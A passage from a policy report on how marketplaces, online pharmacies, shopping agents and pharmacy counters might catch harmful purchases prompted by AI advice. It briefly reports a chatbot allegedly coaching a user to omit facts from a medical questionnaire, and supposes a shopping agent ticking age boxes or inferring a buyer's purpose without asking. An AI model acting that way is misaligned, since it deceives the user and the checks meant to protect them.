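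Selling a chemical only to verified businesses would keep it available to pool companies and vets, but not to people who clean their own pools. The evidence on this option is indirect. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, and complaints in its review *Weight management medicines and services* (2026) suggest two ways the option could fail. Some alleged that pharmacies had supplied weight-loss drugs to beauticians, who were not authorised to pass them on. Others concerned websites that used the names and registration numbers of genuine pharmacies. A marketplace would therefore have to check that a registration belongs to the applicant, and even then some genuine businesses would resell the chemical.

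A label such as "not for human consumption" costs almost nothing, but it can help only if sellers display it, and many online tobacco sellers don't display health warnings. Of 97 US retailers in *Marketing by online tobacco retailers*, 38 had not posted the required warning, and *Marketing claims, promotional strategies, and product information on Malaysian e-cigarette retailer websites* found no health warning on any of 30 sites. Neither audit measured whether warnings change what people buy. A label might well do more for someone following bad AI advice, who doesn't know that the product isn't meant to be eaten, than for a smoker, who already knows that nicotine is addictive. But that person may also dismiss the label as a legal formality if a chatbot has told them that the substance is a suitable substitute.

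Asking the buyer's purpose at checkout takes more work, and the closest equivalent that anyone has audited is the online age check. Of the 47 tobacco retailers, 15 made no attempt to keep minors out. Most of the others asked visitors to confirm that they were old enough, and the one site that asked for a date of birth did not verify it externally. In the Malaysian audit, 18 of the 30 sites had an age check, but only one required proof of identity. The researchers inspected the websites without trying to buy anything as a minor, so the audits can't give a detection rate, but a teenager can easily get past a check that relies on their word.

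One advantage of asking buyers their purpose rather than their age is that someone acting on mistaken advice may have no reason to lie. A list of uses that includes cooking, pool cleaning and veterinary treatment does not reveal which answer the seller wants, unlike a box reading "I will not eat this product". An operator could try such a list on a random half of the orders for a risky chemical and count how many buyers choose cooking. It would also have to keep each buyer's first answer on file, or the buyer could go back and choose another.

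Limits on quantity are easier to automate, since the operator already has the order history. Under the GPhC's *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025), pharmacies' systems should flag several orders to one address, one person using several accounts, orders from apparently different people with the same payment details, and requests that are too large or too frequent. A marketplace could run the same checks. But a cap that prevents a single dangerous dose may not prevent harm from small doses taken over three months, and a buyer can get round it by going to another website.

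The most expensive option is to hold an order until a staff member reviews it. On a marketplace, the reviewer would have only the order and any information the buyer chose to add. Online pharmacies already have clinicians review prescription orders, so tests of those reviews give some idea of how well a marketplace's reviews might work.

### How online pharmacies replace the conversation

In a typical online consultation, the patient fills in a questionnaire, a prescriber reads the answers and approves or rejects the order, and a pharmacy posts the medicine. The patient and prescriber may never speak. A questionnaire can cover the same topics as a conversation, but a prescriber who only reads the answers can't hear a patient hesitate and may not ask a follow-up question.

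Chetty and colleagues tested US websites that sell GLP-1 weight-loss injections, such as semaglutide. AJMC's *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight* (2026) reports that a researcher posing as a patient applied to 49 sites between August and December 2025. Every site used a questionnaire. All but one asked about medical conditions, but only 27 asked about a history of eating disorders, which these drugs could hide or worsen. Thirteen sites required a video visit, and three required a call. Forty-five sites issued a prescription, two of them within five minutes, and 34 mailed the drug.

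The invented patient met the criteria for treatment, so prescribing was not itself a mistake. The sites' handling of evidence is more worrying. Nine sites required a photo of the patient's whole body or of the patient on a scale, but prescribed after receiving one of the upper body. STOP Obesity Alliance's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* (2026) explains why the other four sites did not supply the drug. Two wanted blood tests, one found an existing prescription, and one withdrew its approval because the photo didn't match the reported weight. If the mismatch was real, the other sites that received a photo either missed it or ignored it.

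The study also shows that one seller may know little about another. Three clinicians prescribed for the same patient through two or more websites. Two sites told the researcher that they kept databases to track prescriptions across platforms, but one of them later overturned a clinician's refusal and issued the drug after the patient asked for a refund. The clinician had detected a problem, but uptake was zero because the company overrode the decision.

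Which? set a harder test for ten UK online pharmacies. Its undercover patient gave a true weight, which was too low to qualify for the injections without a related illness, and falsely claimed to have high blood pressure. The patient also gave a fake address for their family doctor (GP). Superdrug, MedExpress, Voy and Zava sent the drug without verifying these details. Boots, Numan, Morrisons and Pharmacy2U wouldn't give a consultation without genuine GP details. Simple Online Pharmacy and MyJuniper missed the fake address but asked for proof of the high blood pressure.

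Six of the ten pharmacies refused or asked for proof, which is a respectable result for a single order, but a buyer can keep trying. Someone who picked three of the ten at random would have an 83% chance of including at least one that supplied the drug. Not all the sales depended on the lie. Voy told Which? that it prescribes to anyone with a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) of 25 or more, with or without a related illness, so stricter verification of the illness would make no difference at such a pharmacy.

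In a 2024 test, Which? could get through several online pharmacies' consultations with a false weight. Pharmacies have since begun asking for photographs of the patient's body to prevent this. In STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs*, an ITV reporter describes using basic editing software to widen their waist, face and body in photographs. Three companies approved the pictures and sent prescriptions within a week. Pharmacy Business' *Doctored photos used to get skinny jabs online* reports that the GPhC later inspected all three pharmacies and found that two were not meeting all of its standards, while the third remained under investigation.

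The design of a questionnaire can make lying easier. One complaint to the GPhC concerned a questionnaire that listed the medicines that would rule a patient out, so anyone who wanted the drug could see which ones not to mention.

The Which? and ITV tests concern people who want a particular drug and are willing to mislead someone to get it. A person acting on AI advice may be honest, and an honest patient with kidney disease will say so if the form asks. Self-reported answers should therefore catch more of these cases than those two tests imply. They may still fail if a chatbot advises the person what to leave out, as the complaint in the Wan case alleges, or gives them a wrong diagnosis, which they then report in good faith. A prescriber reading the form can't tell that mistaken answer from the false blood pressure claim in the Which? test, but asking for evidence from a medical record would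 catch both.

### The UK guidance and what inspectors have found since

Under the GPhC's 2025 guidance, a questionnaire alone is not enough for prescribing certain higher-risk medicines. These include antibiotics, medicines that people misuse or that are especially dangerous in overdose, weight-loss drugs, and treatments for conditions that need monitoring, such as diabetes and epilepsy. The prescriber must independently verify the patient's information. What counts as independent verification depends on the medicine, and for some the GPhC defines it as using "a different way to verify the information".

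| Medicine | Ways to verify what the patient reports |
|---|---|
| Any on the higher-risk list | Two-way communication with the patient, clinical records, or contact with the GP, regular prescriber or another provider |
| For a long-term condition or one that needs monitoring | Clinical records, or contact with the GP, regular prescriber or another provider |
| For weight management | Video consultation, seeing the patient in person, clinical records, or contact with another healthcare provider; a phone call is not enough |

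The general rule in the first row is the weakest, because a prescriber can satisfy it by talking to the same patient who filled in the form. A conversation may well expose a misunderstanding, so it suits someone with a mistaken plan from a chatbot, but it is less useful against a rehearsed lie. Patients can also refuse to let the prescriber contact their GP. The prescriber must then decide whether it is safe to go ahead, and record why. The PDA, a pharmacists' association that has long had concerns about consultations by questionnaire, called the guidance a missed opportunity in *GPhC's latest guidance on online prescribing still does not go far enough* (2025).

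The regulator's review of weight-loss services covers 77 inspection reports from 2024 and 2025. In 49 inspections (64%), the pharmacy fell short on identifying and managing risks, and in 30 (39%) on delivering its services safely. Missing checks of weight and BMI were among the reasons. Pharmacies failed or needed to improve on only 5.3% of all the standards assessed, but the 26 standards applied to each pharmacy include less relevant ones, such as whether the premises are clean, and the failures were concentrated in those on risk and safe delivery. The new guidance came out 13 months into the two-year period, so these figures don't show how well pharmacies follow it.

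In a 2026 inspection, *EveryDayMeds (9012878)*, GPhC inspectors found that an online pharmacy judged patients' weight from photographs taken in real time and didn't always get independent evidence of the illnesses patients reported. The inspectors ruled that the photographs were not a robust way to assess weight, height or BMI. The pharmacy now asks for a live recording of the patient's whole body and another, without cuts, of the patient stepping onto a scale. It won't accept uploaded videos. Prescribers must also check the patient's National Health Service (NHS) summary record before the first supply if they have access to it, and a second pharmacist reviews every order.

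The record check is the more important of these changes, because a video can't show a patient's medical history. In GPhC's *PharmacyOnline.co.uk / Bliss.co.uk (9011378)*, inspectors also criticised another pharmacy for regularly relying on short real-time videos without further verifying weight and height. Live recording rules out the simplest kind of photo editing, but someone still has to compare the patient, the scale and the record.

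The sector shows signs of improvement. The GPhC said that 81% of online pharmacies inspected in a recent quarter met all its standards, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Almost half of online pharmacies not inspected within six months of registration* (2026). But of 68 online pharmacies that registered between January and July 2025, inspectors reached only 38 within the GPhC's six-month target.

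The regulator can penalise pharmacies that don't check patients properly. Pharmacy Business' *12 pharmacies penalised for selling weight loss medicines without patient verification* reports action since July 2024 against at least 12 pharmacies for supplying these drugs without proper checks, and against nine others for relying too heavily on questionnaires. Pharmacy Magazine's *GPhC inspections up 85% over two years* (2026) reports that the GPhC made 1,973 inspections and issued 32 enforcement notices across all types of pharmacy in the year to April 2026. These measures don't reach fake pharmacies, which the GPhC calls a "growing and significant threat to patient safety" (Bone, 2026, *Search engines could prioritise GB-registered pharmacies to tackle online fakes*). If stricter checks push refused patients to these sites, the catch rate at registered pharmacies will overstate how much harm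 the checks prevent.

Stricter checks also burden honest patients. People complained to the GPhC that pharmacies had asked for photographs of them in their underwear, and had rejected wheelchair users' weights because they were measured on a hoist scale. Some pharmacies wrongly blamed the regulator for such requests. Nobody has established how common these cases are, because the GPhC reviewed complaints as submitted and did not follow up on the outcomes.

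### When the assistant also handles the purchase

So far people have gotten advice in one place and ordered in another, and OpenAI has been trying to combine the two. In autumn 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, but The Keyword reports that only about 12 of the millions of merchants on the shopping software Shopify ever went live with it. OpenAI then turned to helping people find and compare products. In November 2026 it was also offering Business Agents, which answer customers' questions on behalf of eligible US online companies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

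Purchasing returned to ChatGPT on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet. An AI agent can now find a product and pay for it on the user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The first users are US Pro subscribers aged 18 or over, who must authorise each purchase and complete a security check, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). They are a small part of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, so for now the wallet must handle only a small share of harmful purchases. The security check protects against unauthorised payments, but it would not protect someone who wants to buy the wrong thing.

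OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on 29 September 2026, prohibit merchants from listing prescription-only medicines, supplements with claimed health effects, recalled products and dangerous chemicals. The prohibited products do not include nonprescription medicines, so a merchant can apparently offer ibuprofen. It is less clear whether the policies prohibit sodium bromide. The rule on chemicals covers "highly toxic, poisonous, corrosive, radioactive, or otherwise acutely hazardous substances", but the man in the bromide case ate sodium bromide for three months before he went to hospital. A reviewer who thinks the rule is about sudden poisonings might allow it.

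OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* also make merchants responsible for keeping their listings within the prohibited-products policy, although OpenAI can remove listings. Given what Which? found on older marketplaces, test purchases would be needed to show how well this works. The commerce policies apply to listings and merchants in OpenAI's own shopping features but do not mention the wallet, so it is unclear whether an agent may buy a prohibited supplement from an outside website. OpenAI's rules also don't apply to the shopping assistants from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

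An assistant that both gives advice and makes purchases could connect two steps that the model and the seller handle separately on the bromide route. If the user has talked about replacing table salt and then asks the agent to order a pool chemical, the software has a record of both the purpose and the product. It can also compare purchases from different shops and, after delivery, ask how the person is using the product. The step where the user approves the purchase is a natural point for a warning, since the user has to stop there anyway.

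Without such a warning, buying through an agent could remove existing checks. A label on a product page doesn't warn the buyer if only the agent reads it. An agent could also tick the box confirming the buyer's age, or infer a purpose from the chat and enter it without asking. Operators that rely on labels and questions would need agents to show them to the user and return the user's own answers.

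A company that earns money from sales, or hopes to, also has a financial reason to avoid warnings that stop purchases. The US website that overturned its own clinician's refusal shows how this can go wrong even when a professional is involved. Anyone judging such an assistant should ask how often its warnings lead people to abandon a purchase, and whether the staff who set the warnings are also responsible for sales.

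### Using the chat at checkout

The argument for using chat context is that it shows the purpose of an order, which is the information a marketplace most lacks. It would also make checks more selective. An operator could question only the pool chemical buyers whose conversations mention eating the product, instead of questioning everyone who buys it.

The objection to sharing chatbot conversations with retailers is that people tell chatbots things they would not tell a shop. People in the KFF poll gave privacy as one reason for asking AI about their health. If these users learned that a retailer could receive their conversations, some would stop mentioning a pregnancy or other medicines, which would make the model's own check worse. Others would switch to a chatbot with no links to a shop and perhaps weaker safeguards. A retailer could also use what it learned for advertising, or accidentally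 reveal it to someone who shares the account. These risks are greatest for people thinking about self-harm, who may most need an interruption and also have the most to lose from a disclosure they didn't choose.

Much of this objection is to sending the chat to another company. An assistant can instead compare the order with the conversation and warn only the user, so the retailer learns nothing new. This keeps most of the benefit for someone who has made an honest mistake, because that person would want to know. But the user can ignore the warning, and the seller has no reason to stop the sale.

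A stronger version would send the seller only a signal, such as a request to confirm the intended use, without the conversation behind it. A seller who receives such a signal only for worrying orders can still infer that the chat contained a health problem. An operator could disclose less by asking every buyer of the product the same question and using the chat only to help the user answer it, though this loses some of the selectivity that made chat context attractive. For higher-risk medicines, a pharmacy already has grounds to ask for medical records with the patient's consent, and records are better evidence of a diagnosis than a chat. The chat would mainly add the reason for the request, which the patient could choose to share with the prescriber.

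## Checking at the pharmacy counter

Staff at a pharmacy counter can ask customers why they want a product, so there is no need to pass that information from a chat to the seller. Staff can also refuse the sale. How many customers speak to them before buying depends on the country. German pharmacies keep most nonprescription medicines behind the counter, so customers have to request them. Finnish pharmacies usually keep theirs on open shelves, and customers can take a packet to the cashier without speaking to a pharmacist.

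### The steps of a consultation

Suppose a man asks for ibuprofen because a chatbot suggested it for back pain. Seiberth, Moritz and colleagues (2020) summarise the German guidelines for this situation in *What is the attitude towards and the current practice of information exchange*. Staff should first gather information about the patient, then look for problems, choose a treatment or send the person to a doctor, and explain how to use the medicine.

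French pharmacy records show what each question can reveal. *Pharmaceutical interventions in self-medication* (Bedhomme, Pradeleix and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,366 cases from 201 pharmacies between 2017 and 2025. In each case, a customer asked for a particular medicine and the pharmacy proposed something else, such as a different product, a lower dose or a visit to the doctor.

Staff start by asking who will take the medicine. In 22% of the French cases, the customer was acting for somebody else. If a man following a chatbot's advice is buying for his 80-year-old mother, the rest of the consultation has to be about her.

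The next checks cover the symptoms, how long they have lasted and what the person has already tried. In 17% of the French cases, the medicine didn't suit the symptoms. Customers often asked for oxomemazine, a syrup for dry coughs, when they had a chesty cough, which generally shouldn't be suppressed because it helps clear the airways. Others wanted the syrup to help them sleep.

The question about other medicines matters a great deal for ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding in someone taking an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting). Ibuprofen was involved in 50 of the 158 interactions that French pharmacies recorded. Customers may also already be taking the same drug under another name. Paracetamol, an ingredient of many combined products, was involved in 112 of the 155 cases with a risk of overdose.

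Staff then need the person's medical history. People with uncontrolled high blood pressure asked for cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine, which can raise it further, and older men with prostate trouble asked for antihistamines that can stop them from urinating. In 23% of the cases, the medicine conflicted with a condition the patient had, including allergies.

With these answers, the pharmacist can sell the ibuprofen with advice on how to use it, suggest something else, refer the man to a doctor or refuse the sale.

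In 35% of the French cases, the pharmacist didn't need to ask any of these questions, because the customer wanted a prescription-only medicine without a prescription and had to be refused. Some of these customers were probably right about what they needed. Many were women with symptoms of a bladder infection who asked for fosfomycin, the recommended first treatment, which French pharmacists can now supply after a quick test.

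### How many problems pharmacies find

Ylä-Rautio, Siissalo and Leikola (2020), in *Drug-related problems and pharmacy interventions in non-prescription medication*, asked 52 Finnish pharmacies to record every drug-related problem they noticed with nonprescription products, in most cases for one week in spring 2018. A drug-related problem is any circumstance in a person's use of a medicine that harms or could harm the result of treatment. The pharmacies recorded 339 problems among 55,296 customers (0.61%), and rates at individual pharmacies ranged from 0.06% to 2.51%. Pharmacists refused to sell the medicine in 71 cases, or about one for every 780 customers.

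In *Nature and frequency of drug-related problems in self-medication* (Eickhoff, Hämmerlein and colleagues, 2011), 109 German pharmacists each documented about 100 consecutive customers in August and September 2007. They found at least one drug-related problem in 17.6% of 12,567 requests, almost 29 times the Finnish rate.

Much of the 29-fold gap probably comes from how the two studies counted customers, rather than from German customers being more careless. The German study included only people who dealt with a participating pharmacist. The Finnish study divided by everyone who bought a nonprescription medicine, including those who went straight to the cashier and whose problems no pharmacist had a chance to notice.

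The share of customers found to have a problem can depend heavily on which customers are counted, as a Danish study shows. For *Pharmacy Technicians' Contribution to Counselling at Community Pharmacies in Denmark* (El-Souri, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), 76 pharmacy technicians recorded their customers on five days in early 2019. Of 2,773 people who wanted a nonprescription medicine or described a symptom, 1,885 (68%) received counselling, and the technicians identified a problem for 352. That is 12.7% of all these customers, or 18.7% of those who received counselling if every problem came up during it. The second figure is close to the German one, though the Danish problems include products that were out of stock.

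The Finnish team didn't count conversations, so the same correction requires a guess. If 68% of Finnish customers had spoken with a pharmacist, as in Denmark, the rate per conversation would still be only 0.9%. It would reach 17.6% only if pharmacists had spoken with 3.5% of customers, so the difference in denominators can't explain the whole gap unless conversations were that rare.

Differences in paperwork probably explain much of the rest. German pharmacists filled in a form for every customer in the series, whether or not they found a problem, and were paid €100 for a complete set of 100 forms. Finnish pharmacists filled one in only when they noticed a problem, so if a busy pharmacist skipped the form, the customer was counted as having no problem. Ylä-Rautio and colleagues were surprised that their own rate was so low compared with their everyday experience, and they suspect that pharmacists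 missed some problems and didn't record others.

The French study can't settle the matter because it includes only requests that led to an intervention. It doesn't count customers who bought a medicine without an intervention, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

### Coverage, detection and uptake in these studies

Each study measures a different part of the catch rate.

| Study | Who is in the denominator | Coverage within the pharmacy | Problems found | What happened next |
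|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ylä-Rautio and colleagues (Finland) | Everyone who bought a nonprescription medicine | Unknown, since some saw only a cashier | 0.61% of customers | 71 refusals; customers' responses to advice not recorded |
| El-Souri and colleagues (Denmark) | Nonprescription customers whom the technicians served | Complete, but 32% received no counselling | 12.7% of customers | 70% solved or partly solved, across all types of customer |
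| Eickhoff and colleagues (Germany) | Requests to participating pharmacists | Complete by design | 17.6% of requests | 45% solved, 45% partly solved |
| Bedhomme and colleagues (France) | Only requests that led to an intervention | Unknown | No rate possible | 91.4% of proposals accepted |

None of these studies had a way to count the problems that staff missed, so the "problems found" column does not measure the share of problems that staff caught. A pharmacy that records many problems may have attentive staff, or it may have older customers who take more medicines.

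The differences between pharmacies still suggest that staff miss many problems. German pharmacists recorded from 1 to 45 problems per 100 requests, with an average of 21. Chance and differences between customers explain some of this, but a 45-fold range is hard to explain without large differences in how hard the pharmacists looked or how faithfully they filled in the forms. Participants were also volunteers, and Eickhoff and colleagues think they were better than average.

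The figures for uptake look much better. French customers accepted the pharmacist's proposal in 3,076 of 3,366 cases. Those 3,366 cases include 1,173 requests for prescription-only medicines, which the pharmacist could not have sold to the customer. Even if all of those customers accepted, 87% of the others did too. About half of the refusals came from people who were used to the medicine or wanted only that product.

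Customers who agree at the counter may still not follow the advice. The French pharmacies advised a doctor's visit in 1,282 cases, and a customer who said yes counted as having accepted, whether or not they went. Eickhoff and colleagues were more careful, counting a referral as only partly solved. By that definition, pharmacists fully solved 45% of the requests with a problem, and the 9.5% they couldn't solve at all were mainly cases of misuse or abuse. The share of people with a mistaken plan who actually change it is probably between 45% and 91%, depending on how many follow through on a referral.

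None of the four studies measured avoided harm, either. A Finnish customer whose allergy tablet doesn't work has a drug-related problem but may never come to harm. About a quarter of the Finnish problems (89) involved medicines on a national high-risk list, mainly ibuprofen and aspirin, so about one customer in 620 could have been at risk of a dangerous mix-up. In 38% of all the Finnish cases, the customer had already used the product wrongly before anyone noticed. The pharmacy gave these customers a second chance to get it right, as it can whenever someone comes back for another packet.

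Pharmacy staff reported their own detections and successes, and pharmacy associations took part in the Finnish, German and Danish studies. These groups have an interest in showing that customers need pharmacists. That is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the profession, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### How often staff ask the questions

A simulated patient is a trained researcher who poses as a customer and records what staff ask, advise and sell. This method comes closer to measuring whether staff detect a problem, because the researchers choose the problem in advance.

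Langer, Bull and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of counselling for acute diarrhoea in German pharmacies*, sent five students to all 21 pharmacies in the city of Neubrandenburg in 2014. Each pharmacy received four visits, 84 in total. On two visits the student asked for loperamide, a common diarrhoea medicine, by name, and on the other two she asked for something to treat diarrhoea. The patient was either her 74-year-old grandmother, who had diabetes and high blood pressure, or her healthy 30-year-old partner. The student gave these details only if asked, and filled in a checklist right after leaving.

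| What staff asked or explained | Customer named the product (42 visits) | Customer described the problem (42 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the medicine is for | 17 (40%) | 35 (83%) |
| How long the symptoms have lasted | 9 (21%) | 23 (55%) |
| Other symptoms | 6 (14%) | 17 (40%) |
| Whether a doctor has looked into it | 3 (7%) | 12 (29%) |
| Other illnesses or medicines | 0 | 6 (14%) |
| How to use the medicine | 33 (79%) | 40 (95%) |
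| Side effects | 2 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

In the 42 visits where the student named the product, no pharmacy asked about other illnesses or medicines. With so few visits, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, but even that would be very low given how many dangers depend on the answer. Staff were much more willing to explain the dose, which they can do without knowing anything about the patient. Their advice was not significantly better for the grandmother than for the partner, even when they had asked who the medicine was for.

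These results come from one city and one minor illness. Loperamide was a reasonable choice for both patients, so the missed questions would not have hurt anyone. The same staff might ask more before selling ibuprofen. The checklist also counted a perfunctory question the same as a thorough one. Other scenarios give quite different numbers. In the German simulated-patient studies that Seiberth and colleagues reviewed, the share of visits in which staff asked who the medicine was for ranged from 37% to 92%.

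Observing real customers avoids the problem of choosing a scenario. Seiberth and colleagues placed observers beside 24 staff members in five German pharmacies in 2017 and recorded 170 enquiries about nonprescription medicines. Staff or customers addressed who the patient was in 63% of the enquiries and what the symptoms were in 43%. The least common of six basic topics, which included other medicines and illnesses, came up in 8%. Staff or customers mentioned side effects in only 3 of 162 sales. The staff had agreed to be observed, so ordinary practice may be worse.

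The team also surveyed 1,068 pharmacy staff across Germany, and 73% said they routinely ask about other medicines and 70% about other illnesses. The survey and the observation mostly involved different people, so the gap between the results doesn't directly measure how much staff exaggerate, but self-reports are still a poor way to judge whether staff ask these questions.

The kinds of problem that Eickhoff and colleagues recorded help explain how pharmacists who ask so little found problems in 17.6% of requests. Complaints unsuitable for self-treatment, unsuitable products and use for too long made up 67% of the problems. A pharmacist can often spot these from the request itself or from one question about symptoms. Interactions with other medicines, which are nearly impossible to notice without asking or checking a record, made up only 4% of the problems, with 109 cases in 12,567 requests.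 This could mean that interactions are rare, or that staff miss them because they rarely ask.

These results suggest that pharmacy staff would rarely catch the problem when someone on an anticoagulant asks for ibuprofen and doesn't volunteer what else they take. If staff ask about other medicines in 7% of these sales, the average across all 84 of Langer's visits, and 91% of customers accept their advice, staff would stop about 6% of the sales. This estimate is rough because it combines a German test on diarrhoea with French acceptance figures. Persuading the remaining 9% of customers to accept advice would hardly change the result, while asking twice as often would double it.

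### Records, prompts and training

A pharmacy that keeps a record of what it has dispensed doesn't have to depend on the customer's memory. Eickhoff and colleagues found that pharmacists with access to a patient's drug history detected significantly more interactions and wrong doses. Part of this difference is probably due to the patients' age, since files were most often available for people over 65, who tend to take more medicines and so have more interactions to find. It still makes sense that records would help, because they show an anticoagulant even if the customer forgets to mention it.

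French pharmacies have access to such a record, which lists medicines dispensed over the previous 12 months. It helped detect only 3.2% of the recorded problems, compared with 12.7% for the patient's medication history and 95.2% for conversation (a case could involve more than one method). These figures show which methods staff were using when they found a problem, so they may understate what the record could reveal if staff checked it every time. A better test would be to have the software check the record automatically at every sale and count the additional interactions it finds.

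Medication safety experts in Finland drew up a national list of high-risk nonprescription medicines to prompt pharmacists. It gives the main dangers of each medicine and includes a checklist for spotting vulnerable customers, and most pharmacies adopted it. In the 2018 study, interactions made up 13.0% of the recorded problems, compared with 3.0% to 4.1% in earlier studies from other countries. Ylä-Rautio and colleagues suggest that the list may have made pharmacists more alert to interactions.

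That is possible, but a larger share of the problems doesn't mean that pharmacists caught more interactions. The Finnish pharmacies recorded 44 interactions among 55,296 customers (0.08%), while the German pharmacists recorded 109 in 12,567 requests (0.87%). This comparison doesn't show that the list failed either, because the denominators differ for the reasons above. Testing whether the list works would require comparing the same pharmacies before and after its introduction, or pharmacies with and without it.

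Seiberth and colleagues call training a promising strategy, but the evidence for it is also modest, as they acknowledge. They report that a fixed set of interview questions makes the guideline easier to remember and can improve counselling skills. Better skills don't show that staff detect more problems, let alone that more customers change their plans.

Langer and colleagues' results suggest that staff lack the habit of asking questions while a customer is waiting to pay, and that training should concentrate on this. More than 97% of the staff surveyed already considered each of the information-gathering questions important, so a course explaining why to ask would teach them little. Staff with a university degree did not cover significantly more topics than those without one, although the sample was small. Rehearsing the questions or having the till display them may do more than another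 lecture. Giving each pharmacy its results alongside those of its anonymous competitors, as Langer and colleagues did, may also motivate staff, but their figures all come from before this feedback.

Of the surveyed staff, 54% found it difficult to ask about other medicines, and 84% said that customers' lack of interest prevented them from giving good advice. Staff may be partly misreading customers, since someone who has already decided what to buy can look impatient and still answer a short question. Seiberth and colleagues point to evidence that relevant questions encourage customers to share more.

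Lack of time is harder to overcome. The Finnish pharmacies averaged about 1,060 nonprescription customers each in the study week. Asking every customer one extra 20-second question would have added almost six hours of work. When the German pharmacists found a problem, dealing with it took a median of three minutes. A pharmacy that doesn't have time to question everyone could start with the medicines on Finland's list, such as ibuprofen, aspirin and paracetamol, where a missed answer is most likely to matter.

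### Customers who arrive with an AI answer

In November 2026, Redacción Médica's *Farmacéuticos alertan sobre ChatGPT* reported that people in Spain were asking pharmacists about illnesses that ChatGPT had "diagnosed". Pharmacy owners warned of medication errors, interactions and late diagnoses. These accounts are encouraging for a check at the counter because they show that some customers tell the pharmacist about the chatbot. They can't show how many others buy what it recommended without mentioning it, because staff never learn that a chatbot was involved.

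The older studies don't record whether anyone used AI, but they compare customers who name a product with customers who describe symptoms. A person with a chatbot's answer is more likely to name a product. In Langer's visits, naming the product lowered the average score for advice from 4.3 to 2.3 points out of 9. Among the German pharmacists' real customers, problems were more common when people named a product (19.5% of requests) than when they described symptoms (12.5%). So customers who name a product get fewer questions, even though they seem to need them more.

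When a customer describes a headache instead of naming a product, the pharmacist chooses the medicine, so an unsuitable one is ruled out before it can be recorded as a problem. This can explain the gap between 19.5% and 12.5% without naming a product being dangerous in itself. Recent Finnish data on safety incidents fit this explanation. *Self-medication errors in community pharmacies* (Häyrinen, Alastalo and colleagues, 2026) found that high-risk nonprescription medicines contributed to over half of the incidents when customers had made the choice, but posed little risk when pharmacists had. If AI makes people more likely to choose for themselves, pharmacists will have to detect problems they would otherwise have prevented by choosing the medicine.

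The size of that change is uncertain, because 73% of the German requests in 2007 were already for a named product. Most of those customers had bought the product before, and one that someone has used safely for years raises different concerns from one that a chatbot has just suggested. Younger people's requests could change the most, since about 42% of requests in the youngest group began with symptoms, compared with 18% in the oldest.

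Customers who have consulted a chatbot can also name a diagnosis instead of describing their symptoms. If a customer says "I need something for sinusitis," a busy pharmacist may accept that diagnosis. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people often left out relevant facts when they described their symptoms to a chatbot, so the diagnosis may rest on incomplete information. The pharmacist can get the missing facts only by asking what the person feels and when it started.

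AI advice might sometimes make the pharmacist's job easier. A good chatbot answer would include a reminder to mention kidney disease or blood thinners at the counter, so the customer may volunteer information that staff rarely ask for. But AI advice might also make customers harder to persuade. Half of the French refusals came from people attached to the medicine they had asked for, and someone who has spent an evening discussing a plan with a chatbot may be just as attached to it. The records don't show where a request came from, so neither effect can be measured, and the 91% acceptance rate may not apply to customers who have consulted a chatbot.

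The counter will remain a weak check on other AI-influenced plans, however good the staff become. Staff can't check what people buy elsewhere, though pharmacies sell some supplements, and natural or supplementary products accounted for 29 of the 339 Finnish problems. A plan to stop a prescribed drug may come up only if the person is there for something else. In Finland, pharmacists noticed 14% of the nonprescription problems while dispensing a prescription, so a refill is another opportunity to ask how someone is taking their tablets.

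### Asking where the advice came from

A question about the source of the advice could bring these customers to the pharmacist's attention. It should be short, and it should not make anyone feel foolish for having used a chatbot. For example, staff could ask:

"How did you decide on this one? Did a doctor or a friend suggest it, or did you look it up or ask something like ChatGPT?"

Customers find it easier to admit using AI when the pharmacist lists it with ordinary sources. "Did you get this from ChatGPT?" sounds like an accusation, and someone who wants to leave quickly may just say yes to "Has a doctor recommended this?" A question without examples would be shorter, but many people would answer "I just know it works".

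If the customer mentions a chatbot, the pharmacist needs to know what it was told and what it recommended. Two further questions would cover most of this:

"What did you tell it about your health and any other medicines you take?"

"Did it say how much to take, and for how long?"

The first shows what information the chatbot had and leads to the facts that German staff rarely asked about. The second can reveal a plan that the sale doesn't, such as taking a painkiller every day for three months. Customers could also show the chat on their phone, but the pharmacist should not make reading it a condition of sale, since it may contain much that is unrelated to the medicine.

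If the aim is to learn about other medicines, staff could ask every customer about them directly instead of asking where the advice came from. This would also cover the many people whose bad advice comes from a neighbour or an old packet. When there is time for only one question, "Do you take any other medicines or have any health conditions?" is the better choice. If there is time for a second, asking about the source is useful because it can reveal that someone who takes no other medicines plans to use this one in an unusual way. However, staff may become less careful when the answer is "my doctor", even though the doctor's advice may be years old or about a different illness.

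Neither Langer's checklist nor the six topics in Seiberth's observations included the source of the advice, so their results can't show whether asking about it would help. A direct test would be simple. Researchers could give half the pharmacies in a group the new wording, let the rest work as usual, and send simulated patients to all of them. Each patient would ask for ibuprofen, and would say that a chatbot suggested it or that they take an anticoagulant only if asked. Researchers should compare how often staff discover the anticoagulant and stop or change the sale, rather than how often they use the new wording.

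If staff now discover it in 7% of visits and the question about AI raised this to 20%, researchers would need roughly 110 visits in each group, each to a different pharmacy, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group, in which staff ask only about other medicines, would show whether the question about AI adds anything. Pharmacies that already record their interventions, as the French ones did, could add a box for the source of the request. These records would show how often staff find a problem when a customer is following a chatbot's advice, and whether such customers accept the pharmacist's proposal as readily as others do, but they would not measure how many problems staff miss.

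## Sales limits, prescription-only rules and trained shopkeepers

To stop a harmful sale, a pharmacist has to ask the right question and recognise an answer that signals risk. Some rules avoid this by applying to every sale. A shop that stocks only small packs of a painkiller doesn't have to work out which customers are at risk, and a pharmacist who must see a prescription before selling codeine doesn't have to judge whether the customer should take it. The catch rate depends instead on what share of harmful cases involve a sale the rule covers, how often sellers follow the rule, and whether following it changes what the customer does next.

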